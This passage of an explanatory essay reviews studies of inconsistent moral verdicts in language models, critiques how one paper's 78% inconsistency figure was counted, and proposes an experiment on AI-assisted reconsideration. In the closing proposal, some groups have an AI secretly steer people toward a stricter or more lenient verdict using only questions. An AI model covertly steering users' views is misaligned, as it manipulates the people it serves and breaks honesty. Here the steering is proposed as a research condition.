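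Remarks meant to sway the models sometimes backfired. When narrators added that they had done nothing wrong, the models blamed them slightly more often. Models that write out their reasoning at length before answering weren't clearly more consistent. Their verdicts changed 19.4% of the time when the researchers varied how they asked for a verdict.

Verdicts were least stable when the model had at first blamed no one or everyone, and most stable when it had blamed the other party. Many of the changes came in close cases, as with the kidney patients. An assistant will also rarely receive two cases in the same form. The principal might say the small shop's mistake happened to her ("I got £50 back by mistake") and the retailer's happened to a friend. A model could then judge the two refunds differently, or fail to detect how similar they are, because one is told in the first person and the other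 in the third.

### The 78% figure

In *Incoherent by Design?* (August 2026), Nokhiz, Ruwanpathirana and Nissenbaum found inconsistency rates of up to 78% when models answered questions framed within a single ethical stance. They tested three small models that anyone can download: Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2, GPT-OSS-20B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The result is therefore weak evidence about the larger models in the June tests.

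The researchers wrote four scenarios and three versions of a question for each of three stances: deontology (which judges acts by duties and rules), utilitarianism and virtue ethics. With help from another AI, they translated the answers into logical formulas and checked each pair for contradictions. The 78% figure represents seven of nine pairs of answers to questions that appeal to duty in one scenario, in which someone lies to a mother with dementia about her husband's death. Across all scenarios, stances and models, the published results imply 19 conflicts in 108 pairs, or about 18%. Two thirds of the combinations had no conflicts.

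Some of those conflicts are also doubtful. In two questions about the dementia scenario, Llama was asked, "Is this morally correct?" One was about the lie, described as a violation of the duty to be truthful, and the other was about telling the truth, described as putting a rule above the duty to protect a vulnerable person. Llama's first answer was that it depended on motives and consequences, and its second was that it depended on weighing honesty against harm. Most people would read both replies as "it depends", but Nokhiz and colleagues counted them as a failure to align because one described what matters and the other stated an obligation.

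The researchers had treated the three questions as equivalent, but the questions drew attention to different duties, and one was about lying while another was about telling the truth. An assistant that turns the principal's answers into formulas to look for contradictions could make the same mistake and find a conflict that exists only in its translation of what she said.

### When inconsistency in a model is acceptable

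These studies mostly treat inconsistency as a defect, but Stenseke, Kierans and colleagues argue in *Position: Why LLMs Should Be Reasonably Morally Inconsistent* (2026) that a model may sometimes be right to be inconsistent, in each of the six senses of moral consistency they distinguish. They want models to be consistent by default, and to depart from this only when there is a recognisable moral or contextual reason that the model makes clear. They also criticise tests that reward consistency without checking whether a departure was justified.

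This seems a fair criticism of the August study, where different answers to different questions may have been sensible. It applies less well to the June results, because reversing the order of two reasons gives a model no recognisable moral grounds for changing its advice. A model that names a relevant difference between two cases is rejecting the claim that they are similar, so it isn't being inconsistent.

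An assistant can also do its job without settling what a model should think about refunds. It needs to find pairs of cases that the principal would regard as alike. It could ask a model to compare two refunds in a separate session that doesn't contain her verdicts, so that they can't influence the answer. Both refunds should be in the same message and described from the same point of view, and the comparison should be repeated with their order reversed. If the answers differ, the similarity is open to question. If they agree, the assistant still has only the model's opinion and has to ask the principal whether she regards the cases as alike.

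### The experiment that seems to be missing

There seems to be no published experiment in which an AI shows people their own conflicting moral verdicts and researchers then track the revisions over time. The nearest studies each cover part of it:

| | Showed people their own conflicting verdicts | Used a real language model | Later follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teng and colleagues | No | Yes | Two weeks |
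| *Beyond argumentation* | No | Yes | One month |
| Venerina and colleagues | No | No, recordings | None |
| The 2026 reconsideration experiment with five pairs of cases | Yes | No | None |

Judging by the chatbot studies, an AI's choice of questions would probably affect which verdict people give up, but the studies can't show how often people would revise or whether they would keep the new verdict. The Stanford follow-up suggests that some revisions would fade. Its finding that views on undiscussed issues hardly changed is harder to apply here, because abortion and voter ID have little in common, whereas someone who changes her mind about a retailer's £50 has a reason to reconsider a hotel's.

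A direct test could start with people who have given different verdicts on two similar cases. One group would see both answers on a plain screen and decide whether to revise them. A second would discuss their answers with an AI that asks whether they see a difference between the cases, without steering them towards any verdict. In two further groups, the AI would secretly steer people towards the stricter verdict or the more lenient one, but only by asking questions. A month later, everyone would judge the cases again, one at a time. If the second group's verdicts differed from the first group's, the conversation would have had an effect even without steering. The researchers should also run the test with more than one language model, in case the effect depends on the model.
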